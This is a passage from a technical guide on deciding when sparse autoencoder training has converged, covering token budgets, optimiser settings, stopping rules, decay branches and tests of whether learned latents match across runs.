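| He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 2026 | 16,000 and 65,000 | 80 and 160 | 20,480 | 5 billion |
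| He and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 2026 | 65,000 | 160 | 20,480 | 9 billion |
| *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, BatchTopK | 2026 | – | – | 4,096 | 50 million |
| *Shaped SAEs* | 2026 | 16,384 and 32,768 | 40 to 640 | 4,096 | 29 million |

The hyperparameter section of Gemma Scope 2 repeats the learning rate and batch size of the first Gemma Scope but gives no token count. McDougall's group say they largely kept the earlier methodology and describe only what changed, so the token counts may be similar, but it is safer not to quote the older ones as if they applied to the new release.

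Activations per latent are a better basis for comparing training budgets than token count alone. At an L0 of 80, the average latent is active about 70,000 times during training in the wider SAEs from *Shaped SAEs*, 610,000 times in the main runs of *Size Doesn't Matter*, and 6.1 million times in He and colleagues' wider SAE for Qwen3-1.7B. The smallest of these budgets may be enough to compare the reconstruction error of two methods if both use the same number of tokens, but it provides only weak support for claims about particular rare latents.

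The budgets also rise more slowly with width than Gao's results would suggest. In Gemma Scope, the widest SAEs have 64 times as many latents as the narrowest but trained on only four times as many tokens. If 4 billion tokens were just enough at 16,384 latents, exponents of 0.6 and 0.65 would imply about 49 and 60 billion at 1,048,576, but Lieberum's group used 16 billion. Either the narrow SAEs got more data than they needed, or the wide ones stopped further from convergence. We can't tell which from these exponents, because they come from TopK SAEs on other models. Still, the wider SAEs may be at a disadvantage when comparing widths from this release or from any project with a fixed budget.

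### Settings that imitate or prevent convergence

A flat error curve can mean the optimiser has stopped making useful updates. Several common settings can cause this, so they should be chosen before the run and recorded with the token count.

The learning rate is the most common reason the error curve flattens before training has converged. If it is too high, the updates are too coarse and the error levels off above its true minimum. If it is too low, the error falls so slowly that the curve looks flat. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* and *Size Doesn't Matter* use the same batch size, nearly the same number of tokens and the same starting point for learning rate decay, but their learning rates are $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents would justify only a twofold difference, not a sixfold one. After 500 million tokens, one paper's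 runs may therefore be much closer to convergence than the other's.

Learning-rate decay itself flattens the error curve. Stevens notes in the online guide *Training SAEs* that Anthropic lowers the rate linearly to zero over the last 20% of training, while OpenAI uses no decay. Stevens uses a cosine schedule that starts falling when the warm-up ends. With the linear schedule, the rate averages one-eighth of its peak over the last 5% of the run, so an error that barely changes there is weak evidence of convergence. With the cosine schedule, this problem affects most of the run.

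Decaying the learning rate can still be useful, since smaller updates let the weights settle and often lower the final error. But Gao and colleagues tried several schedules and found that none consistently reduced the number of tokens needed to converge. A practical compromise is to hold the rate constant until the run seems to have converged, save a checkpoint, and then decay the rate. If the SAE needs more training, the run can resume from that checkpoint at the full rate.

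Decay also makes it hard to estimate the results of several token budgets from a single run. The halfway checkpoint of a 500-million-token run has not been through any decay, so it would probably have a higher error than a separate 250-million-token run that had finished its decay.

**Batch size.** Gao's group found that batch size substantially affects L(C) but has little effect on L(N) if the other settings suit it. The other settings matter because a larger batch means fewer updates for the same data. Gao's group used 131,072 tokens per batch because large batches are easier to split across many processors. At that size, a run of 500 million tokens has only 3,815 updates, compared with about 244,000 at a batch size of 2,048. The 5-billion-token run by He and colleagues also has about 244,000 updates, but each uses ten times as many tokens as an update at 2,048.

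Reducing the number of updates does the most harm to parameters that change slowly. A slow JumpReLU threshold can need 56,000 steps, which would take 7.3 billion tokens at a batch size of 131,072. Anyone who raises the batch size should therefore tune the learning rate again.

Adam divides its running average of the gradient by the square root of its running average of squared gradients, plus a small constant $\epsilon$. The size of the update therefore doesn't normally depend on the scale of the loss. But if the gradients are smaller than $\epsilon$, the constant dominates and the updates shrink. This affects rare latents most, because the training code averages gradients over the whole batch and these latents are inactive on nearly all of it.

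Let $g$ be the typical gradient of one decoder entry on a token where its latent is active. With a batch of $B$ tokens, the root mean square of the averaged gradient is about

$$g\,\sqrt{p/B}.$$

For unit-length activations with 2,304 dimensions and an L0 of 50, $g$ is roughly 0.003. At $p = 10^{-6}$ and a batch size of 131,072, the result is $8 \times 10^{-9}$. The updates would then be about 45% of their intended size with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, and 93% with the $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$ that Gao and colleagues use in many experiments. At a batch size of 4,096, they would be 82% even with the larger $\epsilon$. Averaging the loss over the 2,304 entries instead of summing it would make the gradients 2,304 times smaller, and the rare latents would almost stop learning. Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit from tuning $\epsilon$ once it was small enough, so there is little reason to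 risk a large value.

Gradient clipping shrinks the gradient whenever its norm exceeds a limit, often 1. Gao et al. needed it on GPT-4 to keep training stable at higher learning rates, and found that it substantially affected L(C) but not L(N). Clipping every gradient by the same factor would have little effect, because Adam cancels out a constant scale. If only some batches are clipped, those batches count for less, and they may be the ones with unusual text or very large activations. The effect of a given limit also depends on the scale of the inputs and the loss. It is worth logging the share of clipped steps, and checking the limit and the learning rate if that share stays high late in the run.

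**Weight averaging.** Gao and colleagues keep a moving average of the SAE's weights with a coefficient of 0.999, which lets them use slightly higher learning rates. The average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, or 131 million tokens at their usual batch size and 4 million at a batch size of 4,096. Averaging smooths the error curve and can hide that the weights are still fluctuating. Early in training, the averaged weights tend to be worse than the current ones because they include older weights. Logging the held-out error for both versions shows these effects, and the final evaluation should use the version that users will get.

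**Numerical precision.** Adam stores two running averages for every weight. For an SAE with about a million latents and 2,304 input dimensions, these take 39 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. A smaller format saves memory, but rounding can remove small changes. Adam usually multiplies its average of squared gradients by 0.999 at each step, so the average should fall by 0.1% per step when the gradient is near zero. But neighbouring values in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so rounding to the nearest value undoes the fall every time.

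The stored average can still rise when a squared gradient is more than about three to five times the average. After one unusually large gradient, the average may stay too high and keep that weight's updates too small for the rest of the run. Weights stored in bfloat16 have a similar problem. Near 0.02, a typical size for a decoder entry with 2,304 dimensions, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so any update below 0.00006 is lost to rounding. A learning rate of $7 \times 10^{-5}$ is barely above this threshold, and decaying it would freeze many of the weights.

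Lieberum's group used 32-bit precision in all their experiments. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* ran the language model in bfloat16 but kept its BatchTopK SAEs in 32-bit, which is a good default. If there isn't enough memory for that, stochastic rounding helps, because it rounds up or down at random with probabilities that preserve small changes on average. One can test whether precision is limiting a run by continuing from the same checkpoint for a few thousand steps in both 32-bit and the lower precision, with a fresh optimiser state in each. If the error falls further in 32-bit, rounding caused the plateau.

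## Judging from the curves whether a run has converged

The error of an SAE falls more and more slowly as training continues, but it rarely stops falling. To call a run converged, you therefore have to specify four things: the quantity that has stopped improving, the smallest gain that still matters (the margin), the L0 at which you measure it, and the learning-rate schedule. Let $F(T)$ be the FVU on held-out text after $T$ tokens, corrected to the target L0. The run has reached functional convergence within a margin $\delta$ if

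$$\frac{F(T) - F(2T)}{F(T)} < \delta$$

when training continues at the same learning rate. Doublings are a convenient unit because each further gain takes more tokens than the last. At $T$ tokens you don't yet know $F(2T)$, so you have to predict it from earlier doublings.

A run can converge in one quantity but not in another. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), for example, the share of latents that reappear in nearly every run with a different seed was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens.

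The right margin depends on how the SAE will be used, and one way to choose it is to convert it into active latents. At the slope of −0.38 from the Gemma 2 2B sweep in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, raising L0 by about 14% lowers the error by 5%, and raising it by about 3% lowers the error by 1%. A margin of 5% per doubling is reasonable for exploring a model, while comparing two methods may need 1% or 2%. When *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tuned BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B, normalised MSE varied by up to about 0.5% across a twofold range of good learning rates. A margin below that makes little sense, since it would be smaller than the effect of an ordinary choice of learning rate.

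Papers usually train SAEs for a fixed number of tokens rather than to convergence. Brzozowski and Chung use 50 million and repeat some comparisons at 500 million, while *Turn-Averaged SAEs* makes one pass over about 266 million for its single-layer SAE on individual tokens. Gao and colleagues train many SAEs to convergence, which they define as "within some ε", but they don't give a value for ε. *Beyond Token Scale* gives a margin for choosing network width rather than for judging convergence. It trains reference networks of several widths and picks the smallest whose explained variance is within 0.002 of the best.

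A fixed budget gives every run the same data, but a method that learns faster can look better even if it doesn't end up better. Gao's group found that removing the encoder bias from a TopK SAE did not change the error at convergence, but training took slightly longer. A comparison stopped before convergence would have favoured the SAE with the bias.

### How FVU, L0 and the dead fraction move together

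During warm-up, FVU usually drops steeply, although it may rise for a while if an increasing sparsity penalty is lowering L0. The dead fraction is meaningless until the run has lasted as long as the window used to count dead latents.

FVU then falls quickly, and doubling the tokens may cut it by 10% or more. With a sparsity penalty, L0 can still change a lot during this period. If the penalty is set to reach a target L0, L0 may fall well below the target and then climb back, and part of the fall in FVU during the climb comes from the extra active latents. The fraction of dead latents often peaks early and then declines.

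Later, each doubling of training length lowers FVU by only a few percent, and L0, the dead fraction and the firing-frequency histogram hardly change. Evidence of convergence has to come from this period.

If the schedule ends with learning-rate decay, FVU drops again over a short stretch and then flattens as the rate approaches zero. The number of dead latents may fall too. Neither change shows what more training at the full rate would do.

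These periods are easiest to see with tokens on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling has the same width. On a linear axis, almost any long run looks flat at the end.

| Joint pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| FVU falls while L0 rises | More active latents account for some or all of the gain | Correct both readings to the target L0 |
| FVU is flat while dead latents revive | The revived latents are too rare or too new to affect the average | Track their firing frequencies over the next doubling |
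| FVU is flat while L0 still falls | The SAE is still improving, and needs fewer latents for the same error | Correct for L0, and wait until L0 levels off |
| Training FVU falls but held-out FVU does not | Repeated data, or different text, masks or thresholds | Count passes over the data, then run both sets through the same evaluation code |
| FVU suddenly spikes | Resampling, a batch with extreme activations, unstable updates, or a restart without the optimiser state | Compare held-out FVU, activation norms and gradient norms around that step |
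| FVU drops late, starting with the decay | Smaller updates let the weights settle | Compare with a copy that continues at the constant rate |
| FVU and L0 are flat while delta loss falls | The remaining error is moving into directions that matter less to the model | Continue if the use involves running the model on reconstructions |

A spike does no lasting harm if FVU returns to its earlier trend within a few million tokens, and you can leave the readings from the spike out of the convergence test. If FVU settles at a higher level, it is better to go back to the last checkpoint before the spike and lower the learning rate.

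Ghosh and colleagues' results on Gemma 2 2B show both patterns in which L0 changes. Each token budget is a separate run rather than a checkpoint of one long run, but interpreting the results poses the same problem. Each cell gives loss recovered, followed by L0.

| SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, 65,536 latents | 0.979, 181 | 0.984, 205 | 0.985, 216 | 0.987, 220 |
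| L1 penalty, 16,384 latents | 0.993, 1,400 | 0.995, 1,353 | 0.995, 1,347 | 0.995, 1,290 |
| BatchTopK, 16,384 latents | 0.979, 80 | 0.985, 81 | 0.985, 80 | 0.987, 80 |

With 65,536 latents, the unrecovered share of the loss fell from 2.1% to 1.3%, a cut of 38%, while L0 rose by 21%. In the *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* sweep, which used the same model, layer and width, delta loss was roughly proportional to L0 to the power −0.6. At that rate, a 21% rise in L0 would cut the unrecovered share by only about 11%, so most of the gain came from more data. This estimate is rough because the sweep covered much lower values of L0.

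The L1 SAE with 16,384 latents shows the reverse. Its loss recovered was 0.995 at 25, 50 and 500 million tokens, which looks like convergence, but L0 fell by almost 5% over the same range.

A score can also look flat because it is computed too coarsely. For Gemma 2 2B, the highest scores in the paper are 0.990, 0.992, 0.993, 0.995 and 0.997, with nothing in between, which suggests that rounding in the evaluation limits them to steps of about 0.0016. One step is about a third of the 0.5% that the SAE with 16,384 latents failed to recover, so three identical scores could hide a substantial improvement. If a metric is flat to the last digit, it helps to check how finely the code computes it before drawing any conclusion.

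BatchTopK gives the cleanest comparison because L0 stayed near 80. Between 50 and 500 million tokens, the unrecovered share of the loss fell from 1.5% to 1.3%, a relative drop of about 4% per doubling of tokens. That difference is a single rounding step, so the rate is uncertain. If a run counts as converged when delta loss falls by less than 5% per doubling, this SAE had roughly converged at 50 million tokens, even though most of its latents did not yet closely match those of the 500-million-token run.

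### A stopping procedure

The thresholds below are rules of thumb. Writing down the margin and the L0 band before the run starts helps avoid choosing them afterwards so that the run passes. The procedure needs readings at $T/4$, $T/2$ and $T$ tokens, all at the same constant learning rate.

1. Check that every warm-up ended before $T/4$, including those for the learning rate, the sparsity coefficient and $k$. The last round of resampling should also be well before $T/4$.
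2. Check that held-out L0 is within 5% of the target at $T/2$ and $T$, using the thresholds that users will have.
3. Compute FVU on the same held-out tokens at all three points and correct each value to the target L0. Average a few neighbouring evaluations if the curve is jagged.
4. Let $g_1$ be the gain from $T/4$ to $T/2$ and $g_2$ the gain from $T/2$ to $T$. If gains continue to shrink at the same rate, the next doubling will gain about $g_2^2/g_1$. This should be below the margin, and the margin should be well above the evaluation noise.
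5. Check that the dead fraction changed by less than one percentage point over the last doubling, and that the firing-frequency histogram kept its shape.
6. Apply the same test to delta loss, with its own margin.

If any check fails, the next step is to continue training and repeat the procedure later. If $g_2$ is larger than $g_1$, the prediction in step 4 is not valid, because either learning has not begun to slow down or something else changed between the readings.

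You can estimate the noise by splitting the held-out text into about 20 blocks of whole documents and computing the change in FVU between the two checkpoints for each block. The standard deviation of these changes divided by $\sqrt{20}$ is the standard error of the average change. If the standard deviation is 0.002, the standard error is about 0.0004, small enough to detect a gain of 0.003. If the noise exceeds the margin, you need more held-out text to decide whether the run passes.

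*SAEBench* (2025) gives a rough guide to suitable sample sizes. It computes loss recovered on 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens (about 410,000 tokens) and sparsity on 32,000 sequences (about 4.1 million tokens). The firing-frequency histogram needs a larger sample than either.

Step 5 can expose a problem that FVU and L0 don't show. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M for a billion tokens, then counted the latents that were active at least 100 times in 1.31 million held-out tokens. At $k = 64$, 97% of latents passed, but at $k = 256$ only 21% did. The average latent at $k = 256$ is active on 3% of tokens, so the 79% that failed were at least 400 times rarer than average. About a fifth of the latents therefore produced nearly all the activations, even though the run used AuxK.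 L0 could not reveal this because TopK held it at its setting throughout.

### Why downstream scores make poor stopping signals

Stopping when the scores that matter to users stop improving would be more direct, but most of these scores are noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any difference between runs was noise. He calculated that two single evaluations must differ by at least about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores.

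| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Spurious correlation removal tests whether switching off a few latents makes a classifier ignore a misleading cue. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off the latents for one category leaves classifiers for other categories intact, but its smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

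Chanin also trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated 28 checkpoints of every run. None of the downstream scores separated the SAEs as clearly or moved as steadily as MSE did, and some got worse with training. For the BatchTopK SAE with $k = 50$, the score for spurious correlation removal with 10 latents fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, so ending the run when this score stopped improving would have ended it almost immediately.

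Large-scale probing is still a useful final check. If probing with 5 latents improves by more than 0.008 between $T/2$ and $T$, the gain is unlikely to be evaluation noise, and it may be worth continuing even if the run has passed the FVU check. A smaller difference doesn't show that the latents have stopped improving. Chanin's thresholds cover only evaluation noise on a fixed SAE, but scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next.

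### A worked log

The numbers in this log are invented. They represent a run at a constant learning rate, after warm-up, with L0 at its target throughout.

| Tokens | Held-out FVU | Gain from the last doubling | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.300 | – | – |
| 100 million | 0.270 | 0.030 | 10.0% |
| 200 million | 0.250 | 0.020 | 7.4% |
| 400 million | 0.237 | 0.013 | 5.2% |

From the first segment of this curve to the last, the slope falls by a factor of about nine on a linear token axis but only 2.3 on a logarithmic one. The logarithmic axis shows more fairly how much learning is left.

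Each doubling of the training tokens lowers FVU by about two thirds as much as the one before. The next doubling, to 800 million tokens, should therefore lower it by about 0.009, or just under 4%. If the margin is 5% per doubling, the run counts as converged.

A different rule would be to stop when FVU is within 5% of the lowest value it can reach. If each gain is $r$ times the last and the latest gain is $g$, all future gains add up to

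$$g r + g r^2 + g r^3 + \dots = \frac{g\,r}{1 - r}.$$

With $r = 2/3$, the total remaining gain is three times the next gain, or about 0.027. The floor is then 0.210, and the current FVU is 13% above it. The run clearly fails this rule and would need about 2 billion tokens to pass. Small gains per doubling can still add up when they shrink slowly. The total would be twice the next gain at $r = 0.5$ and five times the next gain at $r = 0.8$.

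The rule about the floor sounds stricter and more meaningful, but four readings can't locate the floor with any confidence. Using only the last three readings, changing the final FVU from 0.237 to 0.236 gives a floor of about 0.203, and changing it to 0.238 gives 0.220. The assumed shape of the curve matters even more. With $m$ for the number of doublings since 50 million tokens, both of these formulas fit the log to within 0.001:

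$$F_A = 0.210 + 0.090\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^m \qquad\qquad F_B = 0.159 + \frac{0.522}{3.7 + m}$$

| Tokens | Log | $F_A$ | $F_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 100 million | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| 200 million | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.251 |
| 400 million | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| 800 million | – | 0.228 | 0.227 |
| 3.2 billion | – | 0.218 | 0.213 |
| Unlimited | – | 0.210 | 0.159 |

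$F_A$ is a power law in the number of tokens plus a constant, and $F_B$ approaches its floor much more slowly. They differ by only 0.001 at 800 million tokens, but their floors differ by 0.051. Training to 800 million tokens would hardly help tell them apart unless the evaluation noise were well below 0.001.

The gain from the next doubling is therefore a better basis for stopping than the distance to the floor. Both formulas predict a gain of around 4%, so the run passes at a 5% margin whichever is right. It fails at a 2% margin, and $F_A$ predicts that it would first pass at about 1.3 billion tokens. An extrapolated floor can still show that a run within its margin may have a lot left to gain.

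### Decay and decay branches

The drop in FVU during learning-rate decay comes more from smaller updates, which let the weights settle, than from additional data.

If the invented run had lowered its learning rate linearly to zero over its last 80 million tokens and finished at 0.229 instead of 0.237, the last doubling would appear to gain 0.021, slightly more than the 0.020 before it. The gains would seem to be growing, and the formula for the remaining improvement would no longer apply. Someone looking only at the last 20 million tokens, when the rate was below a quarter of its peak, might see a flat line and conclude that the run had converged. Both readings would be wrong because they leave out the change in the learning rate schedule.

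A decay branch measures the effect of decay without ending the run:

1. Save a checkpoint with its optimiser state, for example at 200 million tokens.
2. Train a copy for another 10% of the tokens so far, here 20 million, while lowering its learning rate linearly to zero.
3. Let the original run continue at the constant rate, and record its FVU at the same token count as the end of the branch.
4. Repeat from the 400-million-token checkpoint with a branch of 40 million.

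The branches end at 220 and 440 million tokens, one doubling apart. In the invented example, they might finish at an FVU of 0.240 and 0.228, while the original run is at 0.248 and 0.235 at the same token counts. The difference between the two branches is 0.012, or 5%, which is the improvement a user of the finished SAE would have got from twice as much data. Comparing the second branch with the original run at 220 million tokens would instead give 0.020, which mixes the effect of data with that of decay.

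The second branch is also 0.007 below the constant-rate run. Another 400 million tokens should bring a drop of 0.009, so the branch achieves most of that drop with a tenth as many tokens. If the token budget is tight, decaying the learning rate now would be the better choice.

Branches also help explain a plateau. If the constant-rate curve is flat but the branch falls sharply, the updates were probably too large, and the plateau did not mean the SAE had converged. If the branch barely improves, the learning rate may have been too low all along. Training another copy at twice the rate for a while, then decaying the rate in the same way, can test this, provided the comparison run gets the same total number of tokens. A clearly lower FVU in the faster copy means the original run was learning too slowly.

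A short branch gives little evidence about rare latents, which may be active only a few times in the 40 million tokens over which the learning rate falls.

### Judging someone else's finished SAE

The learning-rate schedule of a published SAE determines which part of its curve can be used. If the rate was constant before a final decay, the last useful reading is the one just before the decay began. Chanin's four SAEs are good for practice because he published the checkpoints. Their learning rate decays over the last fifth of 1.5 billion tokens, starting at 1.2 billion, so the checkpoints nearest to 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion tokens give the two doublings that the stopping procedure needs.

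A cosine schedule doesn't hold the learning rate constant after warmup. In *Beyond Token Scale*, the learning rate peaks at $10^{-4}$ after 200 updates and then falls to $10^{-5}$ by the end of the run. It is about 55% of the peak halfway through and 23% after three quarters. The paper's plots of training and validation fidelity are good evidence that the run was stable, but a flat curve near the end can't show that it had converged, because the falling learning rate could also flatten the curve.

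The reported steps, batch size and tokens are also worth checking against each other. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed across budgets, and also that they used each selected activation only once. At their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations allow about 2,440 updates and 500 million allow about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be literally true. The discrepancy matters because their sparsity warm-up lasts 5,000 steps and their decay starts after 80% of training. If the smallest runs stopped after about 2,440 updates, they never finished the sparsity warm-up, and some of the difference between budgets would come from the schedule.

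Many papers give only a token count and final scores, without curves. Such an SAE may be fine, but it is safer to describe it as "trained on 100 million tokens" than as "converged". You can compare it with another SAE trained on more data at the same layer, width and L0. If the other SAE has much lower FVU, the extra training may explain the gap, but so may differences in method and settings.

The strongest evidence of convergence in a paper is usually a repeat with far more tokens. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained its main SAEs on 100 million tokens, then repeated some of the experiments on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M with a billion and got qualitatively similar results. On Pythia-1B, by contrast, SAEs trained on only a million tokens had much lower explained variance than those trained on a billion. The repeat supports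 the paper's conclusions about trained and random models, but it doesn't establish convergence within a stated margin, because those conclusions can hold at both budgets while the error is still falling.

Some papers acknowledge that their SAEs need more training. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) adds a lookup table with a vector for each token, so that the latents don't have to represent the token itself. Its SAEs for Pythia-1.4B were trained on only 70 million tokens, and the paper describes them as undertrained. It reports that the standard SAEs showed no sign of catching up during training. On GPT-2 small, the tokenized SAEs reached the standard SAEs' final error six to ten times faster. This is strong evidence that they learn faster, but determining which method is better in the end would require both curves at convergence.

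If the weights are public, you can test convergence directly by training the SAE further. The extra run should use the same layer, input scaling and token mask, with a fresh optimiser state. Its learning rate should rise gradually to the original peak, stay there for as many tokens as is practical, and then decay as it did in the original run. FVU will probably rise at first because the larger updates disturb weights that had settled, so the comparison should use the FVU after the new decay. If that FVU is lower than the original at the same L0 by more than the margin, the published SAE had not converged on that text. If it is not, a longer run might still improve the SAE. For example, training on 10% more tokens can't rule out a worthwhile gain from doubling the original number.

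## Testing whether the learned features have settled

An SAE has reached functional convergence when its error stops falling, but its latents may still be changing. Feature convergence is stricter and requires that more training, or a second run, yield the same latents one for one. Error curves can't establish feature convergence, because very different sets of latents can reconstruct the same activations equally well.

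### Why equal error does not mean equal latents

Suppose the activations are unit vectors spread evenly over all directions in a plane, and an SAE has three latents and uses one per token. It reconstructs the activations best when the three latent directions are 120 degrees apart, so that no activation is more than 60 degrees from the nearest one. The FVU is then the average of $\sin^2\theta$ over angles from 0 to 60 degrees, or about 0.29.

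Rotating all three latents by 60 degrees leaves the FVU at 0.29, because the data look the same from every angle. But each rotated latent has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the nearest of the old ones. The two SAEs describe the same plane with different latents, and more data would not make one fit better than the other.

Real SAEs show something similar. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* trained eight TopK SAEs on each of two layers of Pythia-70M, using about 200 million activations per SAE. At layer 3, the SAEs' FVU on fresh text ranged only from 0.1128 to 0.1131, but only 20% of decoder directions had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between runs with different random seeds.

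### The matching test

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. A test therefore has to pair the latents before comparing them. Ghosh and colleagues use a procedure from Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2026). With some practical precautions added to the first two steps, it works as follows:

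1. Take two SAEs for the same layer with the same width and nearly the same L0. Leave out latents that are dead in either one. A dead latent may never move from its starting direction, so two runs with the same starting weights could match on it perfectly without learning anything.
2. Scale every encoder row and decoder column to length one. If the inputs were whitened, convert the weights back to the original activation space first, because whitening changes angles.
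3. Compute the cosine similarity between every latent in one SAE and every latent in the other, once for the decoder directions and once for the encoder directions.
4. For each of the two tables, find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm does this exactly.
5. Count the latents that have the same counterpart in both pairings. Their share is the matching agreement.
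6. Among these, count the latents whose encoder and decoder similarities both exceed a threshold, such as 0.7. These are the strict matches.

With 16,384 latents, each table has 268 million entries and takes about 1 gigabyte in 32-bit numbers. With 65,536 latents, it takes 17 gigabytes.

The example below compares latents A, B and C from a new run with latents 1, 2 and 3 from a reference run. Each cell gives the decoder similarity, then the encoder similarity.

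| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92, 0.88 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.05 |
| B | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.72, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.15 |
| C | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.40 |

By decoder similarity alone, latent 1 is the nearest neighbour of both A and B, but a one-to-one pairing can use it only once. Of the six possible pairings, A–1, B–2, C–3 has the highest decoder total, at 0.92 + 0.72 + 0.45 = 2.09. Swapping the partners of A and B would lower the total to 1.50.

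The same pairing is best for the encoder, with a total of 1.88, so the matching agreement is 100%. But only A is a strict match at a threshold of 0.7. B passes on the decoder but fails on the encoder, and C fails on both. A threshold of 0.5 would give two strict matches, and 0.3 would give three.

If the encoder similarity between B and 3 were 0.75 instead of 0.15, the best encoder pairing would be A–1, B–3, C–2, with a total similarity of 1.93. The decoder pairing would stay the same, so only A would have the same match in both pairings, and the agreement would fall to 1/3.

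A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is far above chance. Among 65,536 random directions in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the closest to a given latent would have a similarity of only about 0.09. But the threshold is also lenient, because when two unit vectors have a similarity of 0.7, only 49% of each one's squared length lies along the other. It is therefore best to report the share of latents that match at several thresholds.

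### Checkpoints, budgets and seeds

What the overlap means depends on how the two SAEs differ.

| Comparison | What the SAEs usually share | What low overlap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints of one run | Starting weights, early data | The latents are still moving |
| Two token budgets | Sometimes starting weights and part of the data | The shorter run has not reached the longer run's latents |
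| Two data orders | Starting weights and text | The result depends on the path that training took |
| Two seeds | Text and settings only | Another run would find different latents |

Checkpoints from a single run are the easiest to compare because each latent keeps its index, so no matching is needed. One can compute the similarity between each latent at $T/2$ tokens and the same latent at $T$ tokens. Both checkpoints should come from a period of constant learning rate, since latents barely move once the rate has decayed. High similarity shows that this run has settled, but another seed could still settle on different features.

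A comparison of training budgets also needs to measure how many latents two runs at the largest budget share, because this sets the upper limit on the overlap to expect from a smaller budget. A small-budget run that matches 30% of a large run's latents is close to that limit if the two large runs share only 40%, but far below it if they share 95%.

### How overlap grows with the token budget

Ghosh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on training budgets. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs on one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. A Matryoshka SAE also has to reconstruct the activation from nested subsets of its latents. The reference runs used 500 million activations from FineWeb, a web text dataset. For the smaller budgets of 5, 25 and 50 million, they kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of each buffer of activations.

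They report match rates for the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, each compared with its own 500-million reference. A strict match requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

| Model and SAE | Agreement, 5 million | Agreement, 50 million | Strict matches, 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 67% | 83% | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 76% | 85% | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
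| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 66% | 85% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 70% | 82% | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 47% | 69% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 74% | 80% | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

The share of latents with a strict match rose with every increase in the token budget but was still below half in all six cases at 50 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma, the last doubling added 12 percentage points, so the latents were far from settled. The result depends heavily on the threshold. For BatchTopK on Qwen at 50 million tokens, 73% of latents pass at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

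Matching agreement was much higher, but it is weak evidence that two latents represent the same feature. The encoder and decoder pairings agreed on one pair with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, yet an automated description linked the latent from the 5-million run to medical topics and its counterpart to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with an average similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

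Some of the agreement may also come from shared starting weights. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same latent number in both SAEs, 2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other. With at least 16,384 latents, the chance of this happening by coincidence is less than 1 in 16,000 for each pair. The average similarity of the 2782 pair is below 0.2, as one would expect if the two latents had little in common except their starting weights. The runs therefore probably shared an initialisation, and SAEs trained from different seeds might agree less.

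Brzozowski and Chung report that archetypal SAEs, a variant designed for stability, appeared stable across runs only because the runs were initialised from the same cluster centres.

The ReLU figures may also include latents that never moved from their initial directions. At 5 million tokens on Qwen, 23% of ReLU latents match across the two runs at a threshold of 0.5 and 19% at 0.7, compared with 7% and 1% for BatchTopK. Most ReLU pairs above the lower threshold are therefore also above the higher one. These latents may have learned quickly, or they may have died early in both runs and kept the same initial directions. Repeating the match without dead latents would distinguish between these explanations.

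These percentages show that overlap was still growing at 50 million tokens. The paper reports no second 500-million-token run for comparison, so the highest achievable overlap is unknown.

### Which benchmark scores moved with data

Ghosh and colleagues also ran the SAEBench evaluations on these SAEs. The table gives the average score for Gemma 2 2B at 500 million tokens minus the average at the smaller budget. An asterisk marks a difference with a p-value below 0.05 in a paired test.

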